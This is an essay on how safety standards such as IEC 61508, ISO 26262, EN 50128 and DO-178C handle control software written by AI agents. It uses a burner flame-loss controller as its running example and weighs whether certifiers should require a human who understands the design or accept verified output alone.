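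Requirements for assessors have a similar gap. The *competency framework for independent safety assessors* from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) requires knowledge of the "domain, system, application area or technology". Because of the "or", someone can qualify by knowing the industry without knowing the system. This is sensible for an outsider, who can learn about the system during the assessment, but it assumes that someone else understands the system and can explain it.

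Some employers do ask for knowledge of specific systems. *SC40*, a safety code of the UK's Science and Technology Facilities Council, requires departments to train staff on the specific systems they work on at least every five years. A manufacturer could adopt a similar rule for agent-written software, but it would need someone to teach the engineer. The agents could explain the burner controller, but the engineer would then have to work out whether the explanation was right.

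### Separation between makers and checkers

IEC 61508-1 sets a minimum independence for the people who carry out functional safety assessments. The 61508 Association reproduces the version that applies to software, which comes to this:

| Who assesses | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Enough | Enough in easier cases | Not enough | Not enough |
| Independent department | Not needed | Needed in harder cases | Enough in easier cases | Not enough |
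| Independent organisation | Not needed | Not needed | Needed in harder cases | Needed |

An independent person is separate from the activities of the lifecycle phase being assessed and has no direct responsibility for them. An independent department is separate from the departments that carried out those activities. An independent organisation also has separate management and other resources. It doesn't have to be another company, since a large manufacturer may have an internal body that is separate enough. A small manufacturer may have to look outside the company even for an independent person.

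Six factors make a case harder: a lack of experience with similar designs, greater complexity, a more novel design, more novel technology, less standardised design features, and more change to the requirements. The levels of independence are recommendations, so a company can accept less independence, but it should document its reasons.

ISO 26262-2 defines four levels of independence, I0 to I3, for the person who checks a piece of work. At I0, the check is only recommended, but whoever performs it must not be the author of the work. I1 makes the check mandatory. I2 requires someone from outside the author's team who reports to a different immediate superior. I3 requires someone whose management, resources and authority to release the product are independent of the author's department. For the functional safety assessment, the 2018 edition specifies I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL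 D.

The rail rules go further and limit which jobs one person may combine. Under EN 50128 (2011), one person may manage the requirements, design the software and write the code, even at SIL 3 and 4. At those levels, someone else has to test and integrate the software. The verifier, validator and assessor are normally three more people, so these roles normally take five people in total.

#### Independence in DO-178C

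DO-178C requires less organisational separation between developer and verifier. According to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a summary of the rules by a company that sells verification tools, the verifier must be someone other than the item's developer, but both may work for the same company and manager. A tool may also replace the human verifier if it performs an equivalent check. The independence requirement is meant to stop one misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification.

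The number of objectives that need independence rises steeply with the software level:

| Software level | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 |
| B | 69 | 18 |
| C | 62 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 2 |

Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives counts of 33, 21, 8 and 5, three higher at every level. Rapita Systems may have included DO-178C's three objectives for liaison with the certification authority, which are the same from Level D to Level A. The lower figure for Level B, 18, also agrees with the analysis by Holloway and Graydon, who list 13 verification objectives that need independence at that level. The other five concern quality assurance. The 13 include checking that the high-level and low-level requirements comply with those above them, that the algorithms are accurate, that the source code complies with the low-level requirements, and that the tests exercised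 enough of the code.

At Level C, where a failure would be major but not hazardous or catastrophic, all five objectives that require independence concern quality assurance, so a single developer could carry out all the verification. Small teams get no reduction in requirements at the higher levels. EASA, the European aviation regulator, expects applicants to satisfy every objective for their software's level, according to its guidance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

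One rule about who may write tests assumes that people develop high-level requirements together. LDRA explains that where tests based on low-level requirements need independence, whoever wrote the source code should not write them. The same person may write the tests based on high-level requirements, because developing those requirements is generally more collaborative. Several people have probably discussed what the high-level requirements mean, so one programmer's misreading is less likely to survive. If one engineer and some agents wrote the requirements, there may have been no such discussion.

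### One engineer at SIL 3

IEC 61508 allows the engineer on the burner project to be responsible for the software requirements, the design and the code, provided the company can document the necessary competence. On a small conventional project, one person might do all three.

The engineer can't carry out the functional safety assessment, and neither can a colleague in the same department, because an independent person is not enough at SIL 3. The assessor has to come from another department or another organisation, depending on the six factors. Burner shutdown is a familiar application with well-established designs, which favours another department. None of the factors refers to how the software was written, but an assessor could reasonably count the agents as novel technology. That seems the better reading, because past experience with similar controllers is less useful for predicting mistakes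 when the software is written in a new way. If the engineer is the only person in the company, the assessor has to come from outside.

It is less clear who may carry out reviews. The Association applies the same table to reviews throughout the software lifecycle, even though the table's heading refers to assessments. That would require someone from another department or organisation to review the design and code. Those reviews then become part of the work under assessment, so a strict assessor would not let the same department or organisation both review and assess. The project would need three separate parties: the engineer, the reviewers and the assessors. If the table covers only assessments, two parties are enough, and the engineer could review what the agents wrote.

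The same engineer would face different limits under the other standards:

| Standard and level | What one engineer may do | What needs somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, SIL 3 | Requirements, design and code | Assessment, and reviews on the Association's reading |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | Requirements, design and code | Assessment, by someone outside the department's control |
| EN 50128 (2011), SIL 3 | Requirements, design and code | Testing and integration, verification, validation and assessment |
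| DO-178C, Level B | Requirements, design, code and some verification | 13 verification objectives and 5 for quality assurance |

#### Why agents don't count

Adding agents does not change any of these numbers. The definitions of independence refer to persons, departments and organisations. The Association expects the project's safety plan to name the people who will fill each role, and the competence clauses concern a person's training, experience and responsibilities. An agent can draft a review, but it can't hold the role of reviewer. Starting a second agent with instructions to be independent therefore adds nobody to the count, however many faults it finds. (Whether such a check is independent in fact is a separate question.)

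Under the current texts, agents count as tools. The Association's templates require a project to keep every tool that creates or tests the software under configuration management, meaning that the project controls and records which version it used. This is straightforward for a compiler but harder for a model that runs on a supplier's servers, because the supplier may withdraw it when releasing a new one. The project could still rebuild the burner software from its stored code, but it might be unable to repeat the step that produced the design.

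DO-178C's provision for tools comes closest to allowing agents as checkers. The applicant would normally have to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that people can trust its results without checking them. In Holloway and Graydon's account of the companion document DO-330, even the lowest qualification level requires a detailed and correct description of what the tool must do, and evidence that the installed tool does it. This is feasible for a tool that measures which statements the tests execute, but much harder for an agent meant to find any conflict between two requirements, because nobody can easily write down everything it should find. LDRA goes too far in stating that properly qualified tools ensure that errors do not propagate, since the evidence from qualification may be incomplete.

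DO-178C requires a verifier other than the developer, so the engineer should not verify the agents' code alone. Counting the agents as the developer and the engineer as a separate verifier would treat the agents as persons when they write code, while the rest of the text treats them as tools. It would also defeat the purpose of the rule. Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that the one-second limit for closing the valves starts at the third reading without a flame, and instructs the agents accordingly. The engineer would then review the code with the same belief and approve it.

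### An assessor with no designer to question

A manufacturer can fill the missing roles by hiring people. If the burner company hires an accredited outside assessor and separate reviewers, it complies with the independence rules, but the assessor may still find it hard to do the job those rules are meant to protect.

IEC 61508 defines functional safety assessment as an evidence-based investigation to judge the functional safety achieved. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) distinguishes this from an audit, which checks whether people are following suitable procedures but does not judge whether the result is safe. An assessment draws on audits and validation, but also considers whether the requirements are complete and sufficient, and how well the project prevented and detected errors. It relies more heavily on the assessor's technical competence than an audit does,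 and it ends in a recommendation to accept the system, accept it with qualifications, or reject it.

An assessor examining the burner's flame filter might ask why it waits for three readings, what happens during ignition, and which alternatives the designer rejected. A human designer can usually answer at once, and a vague or surprised answer shows the assessor where to look next. The burner's engineer may have to consult the records or ask the agents. The assessor could question the agents directly, but a fluent answer may still be wrong. The definition of assessment mentions only evidence, so an assessment could comply without any such conversation.

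Assessors can partly make up for this. They could choose a module and ask the engineer to predict what a change would do before anyone runs it. They could also check more of the material themselves. Under the Association's templates, assessors check a representative sample of the software safety requirements to see whether they follow from the system requirements and are precise and understandable. A sample supports a conclusion about the rest only if the rest resembles it. Assessors have long experience of how quality varies within documents written by people, but much less with documents written by agents. A larger sample would help, but checking it would use up more of the time the agents had saved.

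Greater separation can also delay feedback. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) reported that, in the US Air Force's experience, the further an independent verification team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach them. Agents could make this worse. If they rewrite the flame filter several times in a week, an outside reviewer's comment may concern a version that no longer exists. To prevent this, the project would have to freeze the design while the reviewers work.

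The Air Force also believed that the mere presence of a capable verification team gave developers an incentive to work carefully. On the burner project, the engineer has a reputation and perhaps a contract at stake, so this incentive could lead the engineer to read more of the design before the assessor arrives. There is less reason to expect the agents to take more care, unless the engineer changes their instructions.

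### Early guidance on people who use AI

Regulators have begun to consider software that AI writes. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultants' report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes the use of generative AI to write and test software as a particular concern for computer-based systems. The report mainly deals with AI that works inside a plant. It warns that operators there may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who can recognise when an AI system is going wrong and counteract it. The burner's engineer needs a similar ability during development. That ability differs from those on Generowicz's 2013 list, which assumes that the engineer is supervising a human team's work.

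The forthcoming third edition of IEC 61508-1 has more detailed competence requirements, which may give companies a better basis for specifying that ability. For now, they have to derive the specification from the general factors in clause 6.2.14, above all the novelty of the design procedures.

Adelard also expects commercial off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models. This extends the problem to teams that write all their own code by hand, since they may buy an operating system or a communications library from a supplier whose developers used agents. The Association's templates cover bought-in software, so the assessor has grounds to ask how the supplier developed it. But a team's competence records describe only that team, and it may be impossible to identify the people who directed the supplier's agents.

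## The view that those who answer for a system must understand it

The simplest response to the burner project is to refuse it a certificate until somebody understands the controller. On this view, whoever answers for a safety system must be able to explain how it works and predict what a change would do. Test results, documents and even a comprehensible safety case can help that person but can't replace them. The view is much older than AI agents, and its best arguments come from people who were thinking about human programmers.

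### Programs as theories

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers mainly build a theory, by which he meant their own knowledge of how the program deals with its part of the world. He considered the code and documents secondary, though most people see them as the product of programming.

Naur took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. An engineer with a theory of the burner controller would have foreseen the trouble with flickering flames as soon as anyone proposed a faster filter.

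Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. They had the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and access to the original programmers. In several major cases they still overlooked facilities that the documents described at length, and proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. The original programmers spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

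Naur argued that a good change depends on seeing how the new demand resembles something the program already does. People recognise such similarities the way they recognise faces or tunes, without being able to state the criteria, so no document can contain them all. He concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may still run and give useful results, but nobody can respond intelligently when it needs to change. He called reviving a program from its documents alone "strictly impossible", and thought a new team would usually do better to discard the code and start again.

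Naur's evidence for this is thin, since he relied on two cases he knew at first hand or heard about from people involved. Donald Knuth, whom Miller quotes in an essay on Naur, agreed that programming is theory building but did not accept that revival is impossible, and put his hopes in better documentation. AI agents also count against the strict claim, because they regularly change programs they know only from the code and documents. Still, most of the changes that ruined the compiler presumably worked when the programmers made them, so testing each change as it is made would not reveal that kind of damage.

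Naur also assumed that the people who make a program look after it. On the burner project, agents make the program but the engineer answers for it. An agent may have a theory in Ryle's sense, since it can explain its code and answer questions about it, but it doesn't sign anything and its supplier may withdraw it next year. Naur wanted programmers to have a professional status like that of engineers or lawyers, because he saw them as responsible for the activity their program serves. The burner's engineer has that responsibility but may lack the knowledge that Naur thought justified it.

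### Designs that people can manage

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who has worked on system safety for more than four decades, places more emphasis on the design itself. Her workshop slides, *Design and Assurance of Control Software* (2025), define the goal of the design process as making the problem and its solution "intellectually manageable". Designers do this partly by separating concerns and hiding details, and partly by giving the software a structure that matches that of the problem. The potential advantages she lists include easier certification and the ability to change software without introducing hazardous behaviour.

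Leveson's main reason for wanting this is that parts can work as specified and still cause an accident together. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost even though its legs and its software both met their requirements. The legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so the software shut down the engines too early and the spacecraft crashed.

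Leveson recommends removing as much complexity as is feasible and using more powerful analysis methods on the rest. She doesn't think simplicity alone will solve the problem, because she doubts that leaders would accept a system simplified until it no longer did its job. She was stricter about nuclear command systems, writing that "unassurable technologies like AI are prohibited". She was writing in 2019 about what goes into such systems, not about agents that write conventional code. A small, well-structured burner controller might meet her standard for a design whether a person or an AI wrote it.

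### The Darlington shutdown systems

A Canadian regulator once enforced something close to this view, at great expense. Ontario Hydro, a power company, built the Darlington nuclear station with two independent systems used only to shut down the reactor if anything went wrong. For the first time in Canada, the shutdown logic was entirely in software. According to *Parnas Tables*, a talk by Kelly, a retired engineer who worked on the project, the code had 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 of Pascal.

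By 1987 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, lacked confidence in the software, the process used to develop it and the people involved. The programmers had finished the software and tested it extensively, but many design documents did not exist. The Board thought that the software worked but that nobody had engineered it properly.

More testing wouldn't have helped much. Asmis, who had directed the regulatory division that decided whether to accept such software, explained why in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*. If a reactor's containment passes a pressure test at 1.15 times its design load, engineers can expect it to hold at every lower pressure, but software that passes two tests with very similar inputs may still fail on an input between them. Regulators also knew about the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that had given patients fatal overdoses.

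Ontario Hydro had already tried a verification method based on Leveson's work, which proved inadequate. The regulator then hired David Parnas, a computer scientist who, in *Software Inspections We Can Trust*, called software "devilishly hard to inspect". Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, described his procedure for each shutdown system:

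1. Ontario Hydro and the reactor's manufacturer wrote a mathematically precise description of the required behaviour, in tables. They started from existing documents and added expert knowledge of the reactors.
2. A team of analysts went through the code and wrote a table for every subprogram, expressing its outputs purely in terms of its inputs.
3. A different team compared the two sets of tables and worked out whether each mathematical difference changed the behaviour.
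4. Representatives of the company and the regulator went through the results together, with an independent consultant as moderator.

A table for the burner's flame filter might look like this, where n is the number of consecutive readings without a flame before the current one:

| Current reading | n before | n after | Gas valves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flame | Any | 0 | No change |
| No flame | 0 or 1 | n + 1 | No change |
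| No flame | 2 or more | 3 | Close |

Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, give two properties that a proper table must have. If c₁ to cₖ are the conditions for its rows, then cᵢ ∧ cⱼ must be false whenever i ≠ j, so no two rows apply at once. And c₁ ∨ … ∨ cₖ must always be true, so the rows cover every case. An analyst can't fill in such a table without working out what the code does in every case. If the programmer had written "more than 2" where the requirement was "2 or more", the controller would wait for a fourth reading, and the comparison in step 3 would show the difference.

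The analysts did almost all of this by hand. Kelly and many colleagues worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year. One routine of 433 lines, only 34 of them executable, needed about 21 pages of tables, and the complete set filled 24 two-inch binders. Parnas had written that inspectors need quiet time to think, with evenings and weekends off, but Kelly recalls that the analysts' breaks were usually trips to the convenience store.

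Kelly gives two figures for the cost, more than $18 million and upwards of $30 million. Delay was more expensive. On Kelly's lower estimate of the station's construction cost, interest alone came to about $1.8 million a day, so even $30 million equalled about 17 days' interest.

#### A licence with no changes allowed

In 1990 the regulator was satisfied that the shutdown systems would work correctly and safely, and granted a provisional licence for a limited number of years. But it allowed no changes to the software and told Ontario Hydro to redesign it, because the regulator would have struggled to judge any changed version without repeating the whole inspection.

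The code was nearly what Naur called a dead program, one that is still useful but can no longer be modified. The analysts did recover its exact behaviour from its text, which a reader of Naur might not expect, but they needed experts on the reactor to do so. Even then, knowing what each routine did was not enough to make changes manageable.

For the redesign in the 1990s, the developers listed the changes they thought likely and confined each to a single module. They wrote the requirements as tables that nuclear engineers could read. Lawford and Wassyng consider this readability the first priority when choosing a mathematical method. One of the new shutdown computers had 40,000 lines of code including comments, about as many as the burner controller. Software tools checked around 70% of the design's blocks against the requirements, although people repeated those checks by hand. After a change,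 the developers could rerun the automatic checks overnight to see which ones failed. The regulator checked samples of the work and no longer had to go through all of it.

Kelly thinks the original inspection did not make the station safer. In his view, it focused on whether the code met its requirements instead of whether it would do its job, and it ignored real issues such as timing and the compiler. Asmis says the regulator relied on testing to cover the tools that produced the executable code because they had proved reliable in service. The regulator had grounds for confidence in 1990 that it had lacked in 1987, though Kelly may be right that the station was no safer. Kelly himself concluded that correct software isn't enough unless somebody demonstrates that it is correct.

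Darlington only partly supports the view. The regulator insisted that people work out what every part of the code did, but Parnas's method divided the work so that no analyst had to understand the whole program, and software later took over much of the comparison. In *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*, Parnas, Asmis and Madey based their case for allowing software in many safety-critical applications on this systematic comparison, which doesn't obviously require any one person to understand the whole design.

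### Safety engineers on AI-generated code

In July 2025, Les Chambers warned a mailing list for safety engineers that language models were replacing procedural code (ordinary step-by-step instructions) and that fifty years of safety frameworks were becoming irrelevant. Peter Ladkin, who had calculated the failure-free hours for each SIL, disagreed. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Ladkin (2025) replied that standards govern safety-critical code in most of the industries he knew, and that as far as he knew, none provided for procedural code generated by a language model. On whether such code could meet the standards, he wrote that "the quick answer is 'no'". IEC 61508-3 alone has over 50 documentation requirements. A model might hallucinate that it had met them all, but he thought no human would take the claim seriously.

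Companies can't easily ignore these requirements. In a reply to Ladkin, Ellims (2025) pointed out that UN brake regulations require car makers to give licensing bodies specific documents, which closely match those in ISO 26262.

The lack of a provision for a method does not necessarily rule it out, and DO-178C explicitly lets applicants propose alternatives. Agents can also write 50 documents now. Ladkin's point about hallucination is harder to answer, because somebody has to tell whether the documents are true, and an engineer who has read only the agents' summaries would struggle to do that.

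More recent commentators have asked for evidence instead of ruling the practice out. In June 2026, members of the same list discussed a project in which language models wrote five versions of a program from one 23,000-line specification. Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, suggested that different models might make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers had, and hoped for further research before anyone called the technique adequate for safety applications. *Culture Clashes* (2026), a paper from the vehicle engineers' society SAE, accepts that language models are useful throughout safety engineering, but warns that they remain prone to errors and that their output may not be good enough for safety-critical systems.

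### What a signature asserts

When the burner's engineer signs the design, the people who rely on the signature take it to mean that the engineer has judged the controller safe enough, and not just that the engineer will accept the blame if it isn't. To make that judgement, the engineer has to be able to tell whether the grounds for it are good. An engineer who can't tell whether the agents' summaries are accurate hasn't made that judgement, and the signature only passes on someone else's, if anyone has made one.

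The regulator cannot make it on the engineer's behalf either. Asmis insists that the licensee is responsible for safe design and operation, much as a pilot is responsible for an aircraft's safety. The regulator is an extra layer of protection.

But this argument shows only that signers need grounds they can assess, and understanding the design is one of several. Engineers routinely sign for systems that contain processors and compilers whose workings they have never studied. They rely on a long service record, as the Darlington regulator did with its tools. On a large conventional project, each person understands part of the system and relies on colleagues who can answer questions about the rest. The argument supports a ban on systems that nobody understands only if agent-written designs have no adequate substitute for understanding. That is a reasonable position while this way of working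 has almost no service record, but it could become false.

### Responsibility for outcomes

A critic could reply that responsibility doesn't require understanding. The manufacturer could pay compensation when its controller hurts someone, and decide for itself how much to spend on understanding the controller.

The EU's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products, including software, placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original date was 9 December, but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed it.) In general, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

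If the burner controller left the gas on after the flame went out and the explosion injured an operator, the operator would have a strong claim. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must take into account any failure to prevent it. The manufacturer could escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is objective, so showing that nobody in the company had understood the code wouldn't help.

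A company can be legally responsible for a system it doesn't understand. That doesn't help a certifier much, because the certifier has to decide before there are any outcomes. A controller could be ten times worse than its SIL 3 limit and still run for a century, on average, before a dangerous failure, so a manufacturer with only a few units in service might never pay anything. A small company might also be unable to pay, which is why the directive lets governments compensate victims when the liable firm is insolvent. The right to compensation normally expires after 10 years, while the controller may run for 30.

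The directive also gives manufacturers a reason to be able to explain their products. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court can require it in an easily understandable form. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. To rebut either presumption, the burner company would need someone who could explain what the controller did. But it could hire that person after the explosion, so manufacturers have more reason to make sure a design can be reconstructed later than to understand it in advance.

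### What the view requires of the burner project

A certifier who held this view would reject the burner controller as it stands. The company would first have to make the safety software small enough for its engineer to learn. Much of the 40,000 lines might deal with ordinary control, displays and communications. Wassyng and colleagues regard separating safety from control as of primary importance, because combining them makes a system too complex for anyone to guarantee its safety. If the flame-loss function needed only 3,000 lines on its own processor, the engineer might be able to explain all of it to an assessor, even if agents had written every line.

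The certifier would also have to limit how fast the safety software changes. Each change would have to wait until the engineer could explain it and predict its effects, which would take far longer than writing the change.

If only one person understands the controller, nobody can judge a change to it after that person resigns. On Naur's account, the company would therefore need a second engineer who had worked on the controller alongside the first, because reading the documents would not be enough.

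A company that couldn't accept these limits might still follow the Darlington precedent by paying outside analysts to work through the finished code and accepting a certificate covering only that version. It would lose the ability to revise the software quickly, which was probably one of its reasons for using agents. If it refused this option too, it would get no certificate, however well the controller had performed on the test bench.

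## The view that verified output is enough, whoever wrote it

An engineer who finds that refusal unreasonable could argue that a furnace explodes because its gas valves stay open, and that nobody's understanding of the code affects the valves. On this view, a certifier should judge whether the software meets its requirements and how good the evidence is. The project would treat the agents as an untrusted tool that may produce anything, and keep only what passes its checks. DO-178C is already close to this view, since its objectives mostly concern results and applicants may propose their own methods.

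Some programmers outside the safety industries have gone further. Robert C. Martin, author of the programming book *Clean Code*, posted in July 2026 that the only way to benefit from AI agents' productivity was to read none of their code. He instead constrained the agents with tests, quality metrics and other checks, and reported very high confidence in the code that passed. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes the post and notes that Martin has since backed away from this use of constraints.

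Seemann first wondered how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then reflected that reading had never been foolproof either. Some research finds that code review is one of the more effective ways to catch bugs, but it still misses some. Seemann compares agents with self-driving cars, which need to be better than people but not perfect, and sees no inherent barrier to development done entirely by language models. Seemann doesn't claim that the models are good enough yet, and expects courts to hold whoever approved the release responsible, because a court can't imprison a language model.

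The comparison with human programmers is fair, but it is much easier to make for a web shop than for the burner. A web shop finds out within weeks whether its new process lets more defects through. At the burner's failure rates, finding this out from experience would take decades, so the company has to show in advance that its checks are good enough.

### Code generators

Safety engineers already rely on some code that they no longer read. A code generator turns a diagram of control logic into a program. Zinovyeva and colleagues trace automotive code generators to the late 1980s and 1990s, when the tools used fixed, rule-based transformations. With such a tool, the burner's engineer could draw the flame-loss logic as a state diagram, review and test the diagram, and use the tool to generate the C code.

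If a company has qualified its code generator, nobody needs to compare the C code with the diagram it came from. Otherwise, the company may still use the generator but has to check the code as though a person had written it. An agent resembles an unqualified generator, and people who hold this view can say that the rules have allowed unqualified generators for decades.

Agents differ from generators in ways that matter for trust. A generator accepts a limited set of symbols, each with an exact meaning, so its supplier can test them one by one and then in combination. It also gives the same output for the same input, and when one customer finds a fault, the supplier can fix it for all of them. An agent takes instructions in English, and it may handle a flame signal correctly in 99 functions but differently in the hundredth.

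The engineer who uses a generator also understands the diagram. On the burner project, the nearest thing to a diagram is the detailed software requirements, and the agents wrote those too. The precedent is therefore a good argument for not reading code, but a weaker one for not understanding the design. It would apply much better if the engineer had written the detailed requirements, or at least mastered them.

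### How the standards classify tools

IEC 61508 sorts development tools by the harm their errors could do. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a talk from the certification company UL Solutions, summarises the three classes in the 2010 edition:

- T1 tools produce nothing that can contribute to the executable code, directly or indirectly. Examples are text editors and requirements tools that generate no code.
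- T2 tools support testing or verification. They can fail to reveal a fault but can't create one in the software. Examples are static analysers, which look for faults without running the code, and tools that measure test coverage.
- T3 tools produce output that can contribute to the executable code, as an optimising compiler does.

The burner's agents do work of all three tool classes, since they write requirements, tests and code. For a T3 tool, the company needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. No such specification exists for an agent that writes whatever code an engineer asks for. Without that evidence, the company needs effective measures to control failures caused by the tool's faults, which in practice means checking what the agents produce.

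EL-Sayed criticises the scheme for requiring no risk analysis of T1 tools, even when their errors could affect safety. An agent that only drafted the burner's safety requirements would probably count as T1 and need no qualification. Yet a missing requirement about ignition could do more harm than a coding mistake, which the tests might catch. EL-Sayed also objects that the requirements for T2 and T3 tools don't increase with the SIL.

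The draft third edition that EL-Sayed described in 2024 would change this by requiring a company to show a grade of confidence in each tool, from 1 to 4. The grade would depend on the SIL and on how the company detects the tool's errors. A code-generating tool for a SIL 3 function would need grade 1 if the company detects errors in the tool's direct input or output, grade 2 if it detects them only in data derived from these, and grade 3 if it checks neither.

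#### Confidence levels for cars

ISO 26262-8, the part of the car standard that covers supporting processes, already combines impact with detection. A tool has impact TI1 if there is an argument that its malfunctions cannot introduce an error into a safety-related item or fail to detect one. Otherwise it has impact TI2. The company then rates its confidence that it would prevent or detect a malfunction. Together, as a blog post from Siemens explains, these ratings determine a tool confidence level:

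| | TD1: high confidence of detection | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool rated TCL1, the best result, needs no qualification, while TCL2 and TCL3 tools do. The rating applies to a particular use of the tool, so, according to itemis' *Tool qualification*, the company that uses the tool is responsible for qualifying it.

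ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a tool. The company can rely on a record of successful use, evaluate how the supplier developed the tool, validate the tool itself, or buy one that its supplier developed under a safety standard. None of these suits agents. A record of use loses much of its value when the supplier replaces the model. Validation needs a definition of correct output. The other two methods depend on the supplier's development process, and the companies that train language models generally do not train them under safety standards.

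#### Qualification levels for aircraft

DO-178C requires qualification only when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. DO-330 defines five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on the software and on what the tool does:

| Software level | Tool's output becomes part of the software | Tool checks the software, and its result also justifies dropping another step | Tool only checks the software |
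|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-1, the tool's developers have to work about as rigorously as the developers of Level A software. A language model is a poor candidate for this qualification because, as O'Brien (2025) points out in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, an Exida talk, nobody can trace a requirement to the part of a neural network that implements it. But if the project verifies everything the agents write, as it would verify handwritten code, the agents need no qualification.

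#### Guidance on AI tools

Standards committees have started to apply these schemes to AI. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces part of an April 2026 draft amendment to the rail standard EN 50716. Under the draft, AI tools can belong to T1, T2 or T3, and projects should record the versions of any models they use and consider keeping local copies. The draft also clarifies that the standard's table of architecture techniques, which has an entry for AI, doesn't directly apply to producing source code. The amendment adds no technical requirements, so a rail project that used agents to write code would still have to follow the ordinary rules for T3 tools.

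ISO and IEC are preparing a more specific document, TS 22440, a technical specification on AI and functional safety. The scope of Part 1 includes the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a slide deck from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety systems, lists an Appendix C in the specification on the classification and qualification of AI tools. The specification was still a draft in June 2026, so an assessor can't yet hold the burner company to that appendix.

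Its forerunner, the technical report TR 5469, gives some idea of the approach. The Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces the text in *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report puts AI used only during development at usage level B, and separately sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards suffice for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and Class III has no known methods yet that would reduce the risk enough. According to the report, deep learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III.

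If an assessor put the burner's agents in Class III, the company would have no recognised way to certify the product. It could reply that the product contains 40,000 lines of ordinary C code and no neural network, and that existing standards cover C code. That seems right, because many of the report's concerns, such as training data that misses important cases, apply mainly to networks that make decisions while the system runs.

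### Whether a review catches anything

Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, takes the verified-output view about as far as anyone has. Slotosch, whose company Validas specialises in qualifying tools, proposes a set of AI tools that would design the architecture of car software, write the code and tests, and carry out reviews. The company would classify each tool under ISO 26262 and validate its output with traditional measures such as static analysis and code coverage. Very few human interventions would remain. Slotosch describes the concept as primarily theoretical, with no practical experience behind it.

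AI4SDV, a European research project with more than 50 partners, expects AI to support up to 80% of engineering tasks for vehicle software in the long term, as idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) reports. The project's researchers are studying how engineers can check and correct what the AI generates.

Applying the car standard's scheme to the burner shows the difficulty with all such proposals. (The burner falls under IEC 61508, and this argument is inferred from how the ratings in ISO 26262 work, since the standard does not spell it out.) An agent that writes the burner's code has impact TI2, because a mistake could leave the gas on. Its confidence level then depends entirely on detection. If the company claims high confidence that tests, static analysis and a review by the engineer would catch the agent's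 errors, the rating is TD1, hence TCL1, and the agent needs no qualification.

But the claim assumes that the engineer would notice a wrong line of code. An engineer who doesn't understand the code will catch few errors that the tests missed. If the same agents also wrote the tests, even medium confidence is hard to justify. Detection then falls to TD3, and the agent goes from TCL1 to TCL3 even though only the reviewer's understanding has changed.

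Suppose the first draft of a program contains 100 dangerous mistakes and the tests catch 90. A reviewer who can follow the code might catch nine of the remaining ten, while one who can't might catch none. That would leave one dangerous mistake in the first case and ten in the second, but both projects would have the same list of completed checks.

Supporters of the view have a good reply, which is to drop the review and rely on checks that don't need a reader. How well this works depends on the mistake:

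| Agent's mistake | Check that could catch it | What somebody has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Reads past the end of a list of sensor values | Static analysis | Nothing about the burner |
| Waits for four readings instead of three | A test based on the requirement | The correct result |
| Starts the one-second limit at the third reading, in both the code and its test | A test that somebody else wrote | What the requirement means |
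| Adds a restart routine that no requirement mentions | Coverage analysis | What the routine does |
| Follows a requirement that ignores flickering during ignition | A trial on a real burner | How flames behave |

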